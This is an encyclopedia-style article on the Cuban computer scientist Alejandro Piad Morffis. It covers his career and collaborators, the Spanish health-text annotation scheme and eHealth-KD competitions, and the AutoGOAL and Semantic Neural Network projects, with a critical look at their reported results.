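# Alejandro Piad Morffis: career, research and writing

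## Training, doctorate and posts at the University of Havana

Alejandro Piad Morffis is a computer scientist at the University of Havana in Cuba whose research is mostly in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. Many of the papers deal with health texts in Spanish. People who follow the debate about AI are more likely to come across Piad Morffis through a newsletter, which Reletter lists under its earlier title, *Mostly Harmless Ideas*, and which had become *The Computist Journal* by September 2025. In it, Piad Morffis argues for techno-pragmatism, the view that technology's outcomes are not predetermined and that people must judge them case by case on evidence. Research papers usually hyphenate the surname as Piad-Morffis.

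### Posts and dates

Most dates in Piad Morffis's career come from the affiliations printed on papers and from short online profiles. These sources are better evidence of workplace than of rank or duties. The years of Piad Morffis's computer science degrees and first teaching post are undocumented.

Piad Morffis's profile on Server Fault, a question-and-answer site for people who run computer systems, probably predates the language research. Under the short name Piad, Piad Morffis wrote there as "a Computer Science professor and researcher at the University of Havana" and listed algorithms, computer graphics and vision, optimization, and machine learning as interests. Piad Morffis also named C# and Python as favourite programming languages and wrote that good ideas make good software whatever the platform or tools. The profile is undated, and the surviving copy comes from a 2023 archive,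 by which time Piad Morffis had been publishing on language for about five years. The text was most likely written before 2018 and left up, but the only evidence for this is that language is not among the listed interests.

The dated record starts in 2018, with two papers listed on *Alejandro Piad Morffis*, a page in the database of researchers at the University of Alicante in Spain. *Gathering object interactions as semantic knowledge* appeared at an AI conference, and the other paper is an overview of TASS 2018, a workshop at which research teams competed on Spanish texts about opinions, health and emotions. Six more papers followed in 2019, nearly all on language or on extracting knowledge from text. *Overview of the eHealth Knowledge Discovery Challenge at IberLEF 2019* (Piad-Morffis, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) gives Piad Morffis's address as the School of Math and Computer Science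 at the University of Havana.

Alicante's database lists Piad Morffis as a researcher for 2020 only ("Investigador en el periodo 2020-2020") and does not specify the kind of appointment. *A computational ecosystem to support eHealth Knowledge Discovery technologies in Spanish*, a 2020 journal article by Piad-Morffis, Gutiérrez and colleagues, still gives Havana as Piad Morffis's only affiliation, although two co-authors have Alicante addresses. The Alicante post therefore probably did not replace the Havana one, unless the article was submitted before the post began.

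The evidence does not show that Piad Morffis's year in Alicante was the end of a Spanish doctorate. No university catalogue entry establishes the title, year, awarding university or supervisors of his doctoral thesis. The University of Alicante's database gives such details for some people. Its page *Rafael Muñoz Guillena*, for example, lists the title and year of that professor's thesis, the awarding university and the supervisor. Piad Morffis's page has no such details. This is weak evidence against Alicante as the awarding university, because the database could easily lack the thesis of someone whose entry covers twelve months or less.

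A grant from the Carolina Foundation, a Spanish body that pays for Latin Americans to study and do research in Spain, suggests a formal arrangement between the two universities. The website of the eHealth-KD Challenge, the research competition on health texts that the Havana and Alicante researchers ran from 2018, credits the grant "in agreement with University of Alicante and University of Havana". Such a grant would fit a doctorate split between Havana and Alicante about as well as a postdoctoral visit. The website does not name the grant's holder.

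After 2021 the two main lists of papers thin out. Alicante's has five papers for 2021, none for 2022 and one for 2023, on building a dataset for judging how reliable news content is. The author page *Alejandro Piad-Morffis* in the ACL Anthology, the online library of NLP research, has none from 2022 to 2024. The oldest essay on the newsletter's September 2025 homepage is from July 2023, but the lists are too incomplete to show whether he moved from papers to public writing. Alicante's covers work connected with Alicante, and the Anthology covers NLP conferences and workshops, so a paper on another subject with Havana colleagues alone could be missing from both.

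The 2025 paper shows that Piad Morffis was still doing research that year. No dated document confirms which post Piad Morffis held in late 2026. The plainest description of the job is still "professor and researcher", from the undated profile.

### The Havana and Alicante groups

Hardly any of the research is solo work. Five people recur as co-authors, two in Cuba and three in Spain.

Yudivián Almeida Cruz is the senior figure in Havana. According to *Yudivián Almeida Cruz*, a short undated biography in the Data Journalism Handbook, Almeida Cruz is a professor at the same school as Piad Morffis, leads the university's Research Group in Artificial Intelligence, and teaches data journalism at the School of Communication. Suilan Estevez-Velarde had the same Havana address in 2019.

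The three Alicante researchers are Yoan Gutiérrez, Rafael Muñoz and Andrés Montoyo. In 2019 Gutiérrez worked at the university's institute for computing research, and Muñoz and Montoyo in its department of languages and computing systems. Muñoz, a full professor, belongs to the Language Processing and Information Systems group (GPLSI, from its Spanish initials). According to its page, *Grupo de Investigación*, the group aims to bring computers closer to human language. Muñoz's 2001 doctoral thesis, supervised by Manuel Palomar, was already about extracting information from text. Twenty years later, Palomar co-wrote a paper with Piad Morffis on automatically enlarging a collection of health texts. Alicante's repository also lists *A corpus to support eHealth Knowledge Discovery technologies* (Piad-Morffis, Gutiérrez and Muñoz, 2019) under GPLSI, although its first author worked in Havana.

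The ACL Anthology lists eight papers by Piad Morffis from 2019 to 2025, and each of his five regular co-authors is on seven of them. Montoyo and Almeida Cruz are missing from a 2019 paper on marking up clinical text. Estevez-Velarde, Gutiérrez and Muñoz are missing from the most recent joint paper, published in 2025, so only two of the five are on it, one from each university. Alicante's own list dates the connection back to 2018, so the collaboration has lasted at least seven years.

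In this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so the order of names is some indication of who led each paper. Piad Morffis is first author of three of the eight, which are about how to mark up meaning in sentences, how to feed such knowledge to a neural network, and how to find facts in research on COVID-19. Estevez-Velarde is first author of two papers about software systems, one of which is AutoGOAL, a program that searches for a good way to solve a given computing task. The other three each have a different first author from outside the regular group of co-authors.

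### Teaching

Those three first authors are Hian Cañizares-Díaz, Ernesto Estevanell-Valladares and Fabio Antonio Yanez. They seem the most likely students of the two groups, along with Juan Pablo Consuegra-Ayala, who had a Havana address in 2019. This is a guess, because author lists do not record supervision, but two papers strongly suggest that Piad Morffis supervised Estevanell-Valladares. In 2020 Piad Morffis was first author and Estevanell-Valladares third on *Knowledge Discovery in COVID-19 Research Literature*, a workshop paper. The next year a paper with the same title and almost the same abstract appeared at a larger conference, with Estevanell-Valladares first and Piad Morffis third.

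Consuegra-Ayala's case is similar. The 2019 competition, which Consuegra-Ayala helped organise, sent entrants thousands of unlabelled sentences in the hope that the best programs could later label them by combining their answers. In 2021, Consuegra-Ayala, Gutiérrez and colleagues published a study of that idea, *Automatic extension of corpora from the intelligent ensembling of eHealth knowledge discovery*, which used the competition's output. Consuegra-Ayala was the lead author and Piad Morffis the third of five.

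The courses that Piad Morffis has taught at Havana are undocumented, but Piad Morffis's public teaching is the clearest guide to what they might cover. In July 2024 Piad Morffis began a series in *The Computist Journal* on formal language theory, the mathematics of strings of symbols that follow rules, and on compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. A series on analysing algorithms followed in August 2025 in another newsletter, *The Palindrome*. These subjects are standard parts of a computer science degree and are closer to the interests on the old Server Fault profile than to the language research. A practical series of numbered lessons on building chatbots also ran in 2024.

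In November 2024, Piad Morffis published an essay called "Teaching the Mostly Harmless Way", labelled as a first part. According to its subtitle, it covers the "principles, practices, and tools" behind all of his teaching. A later self-description, reproduced in the directory Sidestack, has the motto "Democratizing knowledge one post at a time" and lists education and philosophy alongside computer science and AI, but no longer includes graphics or optimization.

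### How a computer gets knowledge from a sentence

Both groups work on knowledge discovery, which means automatically extracting facts from text in a form that a computer can store and query. Health is an obvious field to try it in because, as Piad-Morffis and colleagues observed in 2019, the number of scientific publications on health had grown far beyond what anyone could analyse by hand.

A computer that stores the sentence *El asma afecta las vías respiratorias* ("Asthma affects the airways") has a string of letters, and can find the sentence again only if someone searches for the right words. To use the fact a reader would learn from the sentence, a program has to find the units of meaning, which researchers call entities, and then the labelled links between them, which they call relations.

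In the scheme the groups used in 2019, the sentence has three entities. *Asma* is a Concept, the general class for any relevant term. *Afecta* is an Action, because it describes something that changes or acts on something else. *Vías respiratorias* is another Concept, and counts as a single entity although it is two words. Two relations connect them, with asthma as the subject of the action and the airways as its target. Once this structure is stored, a computer can answer what affects the airways and combine the answer with facts from thousands of other sentences.

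The scheme has two more classes of entity, Predicate and Reference. A Predicate filters other things. In *personas mayores de 60 años* ("people over 60"), *mayores* picks out a subset of people. A Reference is a word such as *esta* ("this") that points to something mentioned elsewhere. The scheme also has thirteen relations. Four of them, including subject and target, attach entities to an action or a predicate. Three give the time, place or context in which something holds. The other six are the general links is-a, same-as, has-property, part-of, causes and entails.

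These labels are deliberately general rather than medical. Medical schemes often have special labels for things like drugs and symptoms, which are precise but useless outside medicine. General labels can be used for another subject without a redesign, but they leave out distinctions a doctor would want, since a disease and a body part are both Concepts.

A program usually learns to find entities and relations from an annotated corpus, a set of sentences in which people have marked the correct answers. Marking them is slow, and annotators can't rely on grammar to identify an Action, because it need not be a verb. In a sentence about sunlight and skin, the noun *exposición* ("exposure") counts as an Action because it means the act of being exposed.

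Researchers can use a corpus to hold a shared task, a competition in which teams solve the same problem on the same data and are scored the same way. In 2019 the organisers gave the teams 600 annotated sentences to train their programs on and another 100 to check them against. For the main test, they mixed the 100 sentences that would be scored with 8,700 others. They did not tell the teams which were which, so the teams could not gain much by labelling the test by hand.

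The score has to penalise two opposite faults, missing things that are there and reporting things that are not. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the program found. Precision is the share of the program's answers that were right. The usual summary, F1, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The 2019 rules gave half a point for an entity whose boundaries were partly right, and nothing for one with the right boundaries but the wrong class. Suppose a program processes the asthma sentence and gets *asma* and *afecta* right, but marks only *vías* instead of *vías respiratorias*. It also finds the subject relation but misses the target relation. It scores 3.5 points. The sentence has five correct answers, so recall is 3.5/5, or 0.70. The program gave four answers, so precision is 3.5/4, or 0.875. F1 is about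 0.78.

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a program cannot do well by labelling everything or by labelling only the most certain cases. The main test in 2019 also scored entities and relations together, which made it harder than two separate tests. A program that misses the entity *asma* also misses the subject relation attached to it.

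## Extracting knowledge from Spanish health texts

In the late 2010s most large annotated corpora were in English, and those on health usually covered one narrow subfield, as the DDI corpus does with drugs and their interactions. Piad-Morffis and colleagues noted in their 2020 journal article that English resources were still not easy to adapt to Spanish, even though machine translation had improved considerably.

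The Havana and Alicante groups therefore designed a scheme for any subject and tried it on health texts. Their first version, from 2018, had only Concepts, Actions and six relations. *A General-Purpose Annotation Model for Knowledge Discovery* (Piad-Morffis, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) describes its flaws. Annotators had no label for words like "this", so they had to leave many sentences only partly annotated. They also struggled with phrases such as "the patients that received treatment", and could express cause and effect only through an Action. The 2019 version added Predicates, References, seven relations and four attributes, which are marks that qualify an entity.

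### The annotation model

One of the project's example sentences, *Esta afecta principalmente a las personas mayores de 60 años* ("This mainly affects people over 60"), contains all four types of entity. Its full annotation follows.

| Words | Entity | Role in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *esta* | Reference | subject of *afecta* |
| *afecta* | Action, with the attribute "emphasized" | links *esta* to *mayores* |
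| *personas* | Concept | domain of *mayores* (the group to filter) |
| *mayores* | Predicate | target of *afecta* |
| *60 años* | Concept | argument of *mayores* (the value the filter needs) |

The target of *afecta* is *mayores* because a Predicate stands for the things it selects, here the people over 60. If annotators chose *personas* instead, a computer would store the claim that the disease affects people in general.

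Annotators don't label *principalmente* ("mainly") separately, but record it as the attribute "emphasized" on the Action. The other attributes are "diminished", "negated" and "uncertain". Using attributes means annotators don't have to label small words such as *no* or *puede* ("may"). Attributes also capture meaning that no single word expresses. In *en ocasiones cura* ("occasionally it heals"), for example, *cura* is marked "uncertain".

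Some of the thirteen relations express a fact, while others only narrow a concept. In *El dengue en estado avanzado es peligroso* ("Dengue in an advanced stage is dangerous"), the relation in-context links *dengue* to *avanzado*. This link alone expresses no fact, because dengue is not always advanced. Has-property expresses the fact by linking the narrowed concept, advanced dengue, to *peligroso*. In-time and in-place narrow concepts in the same way.

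*Causes* and *entails* are also easy to confuse. A causes B if A can bring B about, even if B doesn't follow every time. A entails B if B holds whenever A does, whether or not there is a causal link. For the general relations, annotators may use only what the sentence implies, not their own medical knowledge. For example, they can mark the heart as an organ if the sentence contains *El corazón y otros órganos* ("the heart and other organs").

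### Why the scheme is so small

The Havana and Alicante scheme has only two roles, subject and target, for every Action. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), an earlier scheme, is more detailed. It represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph and takes its roles from PropBank, which gives every verb its own set. For "accept", PropBank has separate roles for the person who accepts, the thing accepted and the person it comes from.

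Piad-Morffis and colleagues gave up this detail because they expected a coarser scheme to be easier for a program to learn. The coarser scheme also doesn't require annotators to have medical training, and replacing a word with its synonym is less likely to change the annotation. AMR's guidelines lean towards English, and researchers who tried them on Spanish had to adapt them.

Piad-Morffis and colleagues also considered how many researchers would take part. At a 2017 evaluation campaign, a contest with three entity classes and two relations drew many more submissions than one on AMR. The contests differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits the view that AMR deters researchers who do not specialise in it.

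The drawback is that the annotations leave out much of the meaning. The annotation of "accept" doesn't distinguish the giver from other participants, and nothing marks two different Actions as meaning nearly the same thing. A later program has to work that out. Linking entities to medical databases would help, and the scheme's designers planned to do this in future work. They also found that "target" had come to cover the purpose of an action as well as the thing affected, and thought they might need another relation for purpose.

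### Building the corpus

The main product of this work is the eHealth-KD v2 corpus, which contains 1,045 sentences from the Spanish entries of MedlinePlus, a health information site for the general public. The groups drew these from the 9,956 sentences that remained after they discarded questions, exclamations, very short sentences and copyright notices.

Four experts in language processing first annotated 45 sentences together, and used them to write guidelines and train twelve computer science undergraduates. The students annotated the other 1,000 sentences in batches of 40, with two students working independently on each batch. A program merged their versions, and a third person settled the remaining contradictions. Finally, the four experts reviewed every sentence and discussed any they disagreed on. The finished corpus has 6,612 entities, 6,049 relations and 585 attributes.

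Piad-Morffis and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit where two annotators had marked overlapping words. Agreement between the two students annotating the same batch was 0.71 for entities and 0.51 for relations. Agreement between the students and the final corpus was 0.82 for entities and 0.72 for relations. The researchers considered the comparison with the final corpus more informative and called agreement "relatively high". That seems generous, because the final corpus was based on the students' annotations and was bound to resemble them.

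Agreement was worst on some of the most important relations. The researchers had added "causes" and "entails" so that a computer could draw new conclusions from stored facts. Two students' agreement scores were only 0.40 for "causes" and 0.10 for "entails", even counting only cases where they had agreed on the entities. A program trained on the corpus therefore had to learn entailment from labels that people working alone had hardly ever agreed on, although a later review had settled them.

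### Scoring a program

The competition used precision, recall and F1, as in the asthma example earlier. In the full formula, $C$ is the number of correct entities and relations, and $P$ is the number of entities with partly right boundaries. $I$ counts entities with the right boundaries but the wrong class, $M$ counts missing items, and $S$ counts spurious ones, which the program reported although they are not in the reference annotation:

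$$\text{precision} = \frac{C + \frac{1}{2}P}{C + I + P + S} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C + \frac{1}{2}P}{C + I + P + M}$$

One long phrase can earn partial credit for only one entity. Without that rule, a program could collect points by marking most of a sentence as a single Concept.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program processes the sentence about people over 60 and treats *personas mayores de 60 años* as one Concept. It also finds *esta*, *afecta* and the subject relation, and makes the long phrase the target. The phrase gets half a point for overlapping with *personas*, while *mayores* and *60 años* count as missing. The target relation is spurious, since the correct one points to *mayores*, and three of the four correct relations are missing. So $C$ is 3, $P$ is 1, $S$ is 1 and $M$ is 5. Precision is 3.5/5, or 0.70, recall is 3.5/9, or 0.39, and F1 is 0.50. Most readers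 would think the program had understood the sentence. A program can therefore score low because it split a sentence differently from the annotators, even if it got the facts right.

To measure human performance, the researchers had one of the original expert annotators label the 2019 test sentences again six months later. The annotator scored 0.727 on the full task, 0.861 on entities and 0.735 on relations. Their 2019 methodology required someone who had never seen the sentences, but the experts had reviewed them all, so a newcomer would probably have scored lower.

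### The competitions from 2018 to 2021

The shared task began in 2018 with the smaller scheme, and most entrants combined hand-written rules with machine learning. By 2019, when 30 teams registered and 10 submitted results, entrants no longer used rules alone. The table gives the best F1 scores since then. For the relations test, the organisers gave each program the correct entities in advance.

| Edition | Teams with results | Full task | Entities only | Relations only |
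|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 0.639 (TALP-UPC) | 0.820 (TALP-UPC) | 0.626 (TALP-UPC) |
| 2020 | 8 | 0.665 (Vicomtech) | 0.825 (SINAI) | 0.633 (IXA-NER-RE) |
| 2021 | 9 | 0.531 (Vicomtech) | 0.706 (PUCRJ-PUCPR-UFMG) | 0.430 (IXA) |

In 2019 TALP-UPC won all three tests. Its program found entities and relations together, while every other team found the entities first and then the links between them. Its lead was small on entities but large on relations, where the next team scored 0.533. TALP-UPC also trained its program on data from the 2018 edition, and Piad-Morffis and colleagues said they could not tell whether the joint training or a better model explained its success.

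They tried to separate the effects of different techniques with a linear regression, but the results are weak evidence. The regression estimated the effects of eleven techniques from the scores of ten systems, and only TALP-UPC had used the joint approach. There is stronger evidence that the systems mostly found the labels that were common in the training data and missed the rare ones. References were the main exception, since a short list of words covers most of them.

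The 2020 edition added a test of whether programs could adapt to another subject. Teams got 100 annotated sentences from Wikinews, a news site, and had to annotate 100 more. *Overview of the eHealth Knowledge Discovery Challenge at IberLEF 2020* (Piad-Morffis, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2020) reports that TALP-UPC again had the best score, 0.583, compared with its 0.626 on health. That drop is modest for so little new training data, and it is probably the best evidence from the competitions that the general labels were worth having. The score of Vicomtech's program, which won the full task, fell further, from 0.665 to 0.563.

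By then seven of the eight teams used contextual embeddings, which represent a word by numbers that depend on the words around it. Most took these from BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Piad-Morffis and colleagues concluded that joint systems consistently did better when a program had to find both entities and relations. The two joint systems came first and second on the full task, but the second beat UH-MAJA-KD, which did the two steps separately, by only 0.001. The winners of the single-task tests did much worse on the full task, where SINAI, the best at entities, scored only 0.420.

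For 2021 the organisers added some English sentences and more subjects besides health. ODESIA's catalogue entry for the Spanish data, *eHealth-KD-ES*, lists 1,500 sentences for training and 150 for testing, drawn from news, encyclopedia entries and scientific papers. IberLEF (2021), the forum that hosted the competition, published results for nine named teams. Vicomtech won the full task by less than 0.003. Vicomtech (2021) reports that this was its second win in a row and that its neural networks again handled entities and relations jointly.

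The lower scores in 2021 do not show that programs had got worse. The score of the organisers' baseline, a simple program included for comparison, also fell, from 0.430 in 2019 to 0.232. The 2019 baseline only looked up words and pairs it had seen in training. If the 2021 baseline worked the same way, the new test had much less in common with the training sentences.

All these scores date from before ChatGPT and don't show what large language models (LLMs) can do now. In 2020 Piad-Morffis and colleagues expected BERT and similar models to become dominant, which happened within months. They also doubted that statistical learning from detailed, hand-annotated examples would ever be enough on its own, because the examples take so long to produce. That doubt doesn't apply directly to LLMs, which learn mostly from unannotated text.

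IberLEF (2024) lists Piad Morffis among the 2024 edition's ten organisers, who are from Alicante and Havana. That edition had little in common with the earlier ones. It used English abstracts, dropped relations, and replaced the four general classes with 40 types adapted from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. The page gives 22 March 2024 as the date for results but does not list any, so it is unclear whether the competition was completed.

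### Making annotation cheaper

Annotating one sentence could involve two students, a third annotator and four experts, so the groups looked for ways to need less of their time. One was active learning, in which a program chooses which sentences people annotate next. In *Active Learning for Assisted Corpus Construction* (2021), Cañizares-Díaz, Piad-Morffis and colleagues built a tool that works in small batches. After each batch, it retrains one model for entities and another for relations, then ranks the remaining sentences by how uncertain the models are about them.

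The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a model gives label $l$ the probability $p_l$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$$

This is 0 when the model gives one label all the probability, and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The tool takes the average entropy of a sentence's predicted entities, $\hat{H}(E)$, and of its predicted relations, $\hat{H}(R)$, and ranks sentence $s$ by

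$$I(s) = \left[\hat{H}(E) + \hat{H}(R)\right] \times ID(s)^{\beta}$$

$ID(s)$ is the sentence's average similarity to the most similar sentences already annotated, and $\beta$ sets how much that similarity counts. The similarity term keeps the tool from wasting annotators' time on highly unusual sentences, but the tool may then choose too many sentences like those already annotated.

Cañizares-Díaz and colleagues tested this in a simulation on 1,000 already annotated sentences, revealing the annotations to the program batch by batch. The models needed 880 sentences in the original order to match their performance on the whole set, but between 530 and 580 with active learning, roughly 35–40% fewer.

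The tool can also suggest annotations for people to correct. To estimate how much time this would save, the researchers counted adding an annotation from scratch as 1 unit of time, approving a correct suggestion as 0.25, fixing a partly correct one as 0.5, and removing a wrong one as 2. A wrong suggestion therefore adds more time than two correct ones save. The best setting cut the estimated time by 24%. It offered suggestions for entities but practically none for relations, because the relation model's F1 was at most 0.27.

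The best-known figure from the paper, a combined saving of up to 60%, comes from multiplying 530 sentences by 0.76 and comparing the result with the full 1,000. But the 35–40% saving is relative to 880 sentences, which makes the combined saving about 54%. Both figures assume that the two savings are independent. The effort estimates are also guesses, since the researchers timed no one. The smaller corpus is as good as the full one only for training the two simple models in the simulation. A stronger model might have learned something from the sentences left out.

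The other approach combined the 2019 teams' answers for the extra sentences and needed no new human annotation. Consuegra-Ayala and colleagues treated each program's label as a vote, then used a search procedure to test rules for weighting and accepting votes against 300 sentences with known answers. The chosen rule followed whichever submission had been best at each label. This produced 8,000 automatically annotated sentences, nearly eight times as many as in the original corpus.

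On the full task of the 2019 test, the combination scored only slightly higher than the best single program, TALP-UPC (0.647 against 0.639), and it was slightly worse on relations alone. Adding the 8,000 sentences to the training data of a simple program raised its score from 0.533 to 0.556 on the full task, but only from 0.356 to 0.363 on relations. The 2019 programs were weak at relations, and combining them couldn't recover links that none of them had found. In most of the sentences, only 20–30% of the programs supported the average annotation.

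This work also exposed a weakness in the competition's score. The search for the highest F1 produced a combination that never reported the relations causes, entails or has-property, which are so rare that leaving them out lowered the score less than getting them wrong. For the published corpus, Consuegra-Ayala and colleagues switched to a version of F1 that gives every label equal weight.

The groups applied the scheme to English in their study of COVID-19 research, an early test of the claim that the labels do not depend on language. According to the abstract on Piad-Morffis's ACL Anthology page, they chose 500 sentences from CORD-19, a large collection of papers related to the disease, and annotated each one twice by hand. They then ran a basic extraction program on 100,959 sentences. The researchers called the results preliminary and discussed the most interesting facts the program had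 found. Such a selection can show that the program finds useful facts, but not how many of the others were wrong.

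## Software for automated machine learning and for combining rules with neural networks

Researchers who have an annotated corpus still have to decide how to split the text, how to turn words into numbers, which model to train and which settings to use at every step. Automated machine learning (AutoML) leaves those choices to a search program. The Havana and Alicante groups built AutoGOAL, an open-source Python library for AutoML.

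AutoGOAL is mainly Suilan Estevez-Velarde's work. Piad Morffis is second of six authors on *Demo Application for the AutoGOAL Framework* (Estevez-Velarde, Piad-Morffis and colleagues, 2020), but did not co-write *Automatic Discovery of Heterogeneous Machine Learning Pipelines* (Estevez-Velarde, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the method in full. The contributor list on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, credits both with code, tests and documentation, and Estevez-Velarde also with ideas. Piad Morffis also wrote a tutorial for non-experts, *Introduction to Automated Machine Learning in Python with AutoGOAL*.

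The same line of research led to Estevez-Velarde's doctoral thesis at Alicante, *Descubrimiento Automático de Flujos de Aprendizaje de Máquina basado en Gramáticas Probabilísticas*. Its title page lists the Carolina Foundation and the two universities as funders. The Carolina grant mentioned in the groups' papers may therefore have been Estevez-Velarde's, so it is weaker evidence about Piad Morffis's own doctorate.

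### How AutoGOAL finds a solution

A user gives AutoGOAL a set of examples with their correct answers, the input and output data types, and a measure of success, which is accuracy by default. If the task is to sort tweets into humorous and not humorous, for example, the input type is a list of sentences and the output type is a list of categories.

AutoGOAL offers 133 algorithms from seven existing libraries and labels each algorithm with the types of data it accepts and produces. Its 26 data types are more specific than Python's own. For example, AutoGOAL has separate types for documents, sentences and words, all of which Python treats as strings.

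AutoGOAL links two algorithms if the second accepts what the first produces. It then searches forwards from the input type and backwards from the output type, and discards every algorithm it does not reach from both ends. Any path through the remaining algorithms is a valid pipeline, a chain of algorithms that turns the user's input into the desired output. One pipeline might split text into words with the NLTK library, turn the words into numbers with Gensim, compress the numbers with scikit-learn and classify the result with a neural network from Keras.

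Most algorithms also have settings. For each algorithm, AutoGOAL builds a small grammar, a set of rules listing the settings and their permitted values. *Solving Heterogeneous AutoML Problems with AutoGOAL* (Estevez-Velarde, Piad-Morffis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of logistic regression, a simple classifier, with one setting that is either "l1" or "l2" and another that is any number from 0.1 to 10. A setting can itself be an algorithm with its own grammar.

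If $S'$ is the set of valid pipelines and $\varphi(p)$ is the score of pipeline $p$, the task is to find

$$\arg\max_{p \in S'} \varphi(p) \quad \text{such that} \quad p : T_{\text{in}} \to T_{\text{out}}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the user's two data types. There are far too many pipelines to try them all, so AutoGOAL samples them, starting with neutral probabilities for every choice. It trains and scores a batch of random pipelines, keeps the best few, and moves the probabilities towards the choices those few have in common. A pipeline that crashes, runs out of memory or takes too long scores 0, so the search gradually stops proposing ones like it.

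In the benchmark tests, AutoGOAL kept the best 20 pipelines from each batch of 100 and used a learning rate of 0.05. If "l2" started with a probability of 0.5 and 16 of the best 20 pipelines used it, the new probability would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.515, assuming the update is a plain weighted average. At this rate, it takes many batches for any option to become much more likely than the others.

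At the end, the user gets the best pipeline found. The final probabilities are also available and roughly indicate which algorithms tended to work well on the problem.

### How well it did

Estevez-Velarde and colleagues ran AutoGOAL on seven standard datasets, 20 times each, with a limit of one hour or 10,000 iterations per run. They took the results of four other AutoML tools from an earlier paper on one of them, ML-Plan. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers, so lower is better. (The two demo papers print the same figures under the label "accuracy", which is a mistake.)

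| Dataset | AutoGOAL | Best other result | Worst other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.60 | 0.34 (ML-Plan) | 1.38 (Auto-Sklearn) |
| Credit-G | 27.01 | 23.91 (TPOT) | 26.50 (Auto-WEKA) |
| Abalone | 74.33 | 73.14 (TPOT) | 82.92 (Auto-Sklearn) |
| Shuttle | 0.11 | 0.01 (ML-Plan) | 0.12 (Auto-WEKA) |
| Yeast | 39.94 | 38.47 (TPOT) | 40.51 (Auto-Sklearn) |
| Dorothea | 5.97 | 6.02 (Auto-Sklearn) | 8.69 (ML-Plan) |
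| Gisette | 2.25 | 2.24 (Auto-Sklearn) | 3.90 (Auto-WEKA) |

AutoGOAL had the lowest error on Dorothea and the highest on Credit-G. The researchers reported that its results did not differ significantly from the best or worst of the other systems on any dataset, but their figures make this doubtful. On Shuttle, the standard deviation was 0.04 for AutoGOAL and 0.01 for ML-Plan. If both averages come from 20 runs, the gap is about eleven standard errors on Shuttle and more than three on Credit-G. "Comparable" is still a fair description for practical purposes, since the Shuttle gap is a tenth of a percentage point.

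The more interesting tests were two 2019 competitions on Spanish text, because the other AutoML tools could not handle such problems without a lot of adaptation. They compared AutoGOAL with programs that people had designed by hand. In HAHA, where the task was to identify humorous tweets, AutoGOAL's F1 was 78.9, higher than that of 14 of the 18 entrants, and the winner's was 82.1. In MEDDOCAN, where the task was to find privacy-sensitive details in medical documents, AutoGOAL scored 96.01. Two of the 16 entrants did better, the best with 96.96, and a third had the same score.

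The researchers spent about one hour preparing AutoGOAL for HAHA and four for MEDDOCAN, mostly formatting the data. AutoGOAL then ran for about 20 hours on HAHA and 48 on MEDDOCAN, using a computer with two powerful graphics cards.

The HAHA result is weak evidence about the search method, though. The researchers stopped the run after 115 iterations of roughly ten minutes each, or about 115 pipelines. If AutoGOAL used batches of 100, as on the benchmarks, it would have updated its probabilities only once. The winning pipeline fed the output of BERT into a second neural network, and the best MEDDOCAN pipeline had much the same design. Much of the performance is probably due to BERT and to the type labels that let AutoGOAL connect it to other software automatically.

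AutoGOAL's hand-written rules specify which algorithms can be used together. They would be the same for tweets and medical records, so AutoGOAL doesn't combine learned models with knowledge of a subject. A few of its optional components look words up in Wikipedia or WordNet, a database of word meanings, but neither winning pipeline used them.

### Semantic Neural Networks

Piad Morffis led an earlier project that tried to put explicit knowledge inside a neural network. In *A Neural Network Component for Knowledge-Based Semantic Representations of Text* (2019), Piad-Morffis, Muñoz and colleagues aimed for a network whose parts a person could interpret. The designers of a Semantic Neural Network (SNN) assign each group of neurons a meaning from a knowledge base, a store of facts such as who directed which film, whereas in an ordinary network nobody decides in advance what a group will represent.

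The knowledge base fixes the layout. Each class of thing gets an entity block, and each relation gets a relation block connected to the two classes it links. In the experiment, the knowledge base came from the film site IMDB and had two classes, Person and Movie, and twelve relations, including actor, director and composer. If $x$ records which words occur in a text, the blocks compute

$$h_e = W_e\,x \qquad\qquad h_r = W_r\,[h_{e_1};\,h_{e_2}]$$

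Here $h_e$ is a list of ten numbers for an entity class, and $h_r$ is a list of twenty for a relation, calculated from the two entity lists joined end to end. The weights $W_e$ and $W_r$ come from training. Every block also has an indicator, a single neuron that should be active when the block's concept is relevant to the text. For a sentence praising Ben Kingsley in *Schindler's List*, the indicators for Person, Movie and actor should be active.

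In training, the SNN first learns from the knowledge base alone, by predicting which entities and relations a piece of text refers to. The designers then attach its output to a larger network and train that network on the actual task. They keep the SNN's weights fixed at first, because the new layers start with random weights and would otherwise disrupt what the SNN had learned. Once the new layers have stabilized, all the weights can change.

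The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in a corpus with 1,000 of each, where guessing would get 50% right. The network with the SNN got 67.82% right on the test set. An ordinary network with almost the same number of adjustable weights, about 5.5 million, got 64.47%.

Piad-Morffis and colleagues called this advantage small but statistically significant, with a p-value of about $10^{-39}$. That value is far too small for one test on so few reviews. Even if all 2,000 had been in the test set, the usual comparison of two proportions would give about 0.03. They also didn't test an SNN without the IMDB training, so the layout alone, rather than the film facts, could explain the improvement.

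The SNN probably did not learn many film facts. Pre-training used 300,000 examples from a knowledge base with about 27 million facts. Each relation block had only 400 weights in its main matrix, and the one for directors had nearly 2.9 million pairs to represent. The vocabulary came from a standard English dictionary, which would leave out many surnames. The SNN scored between 0.976 and 1.00 on its pre-training checks, but those checks were probably easy, since the network had so little capacity to store individual facts.

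The researchers thought the main benefit was that people could read the indicators to see why a network gave its answer. They illustrated this with a diagram but did not test it. The final stage of training makes this benefit less certain because all the weights can then change, so the "director" block may stop representing directors. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the SNN with the stronger network designs of the time, and presented it as a component to add to them.

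### Knowledge from several sources, and human judgement

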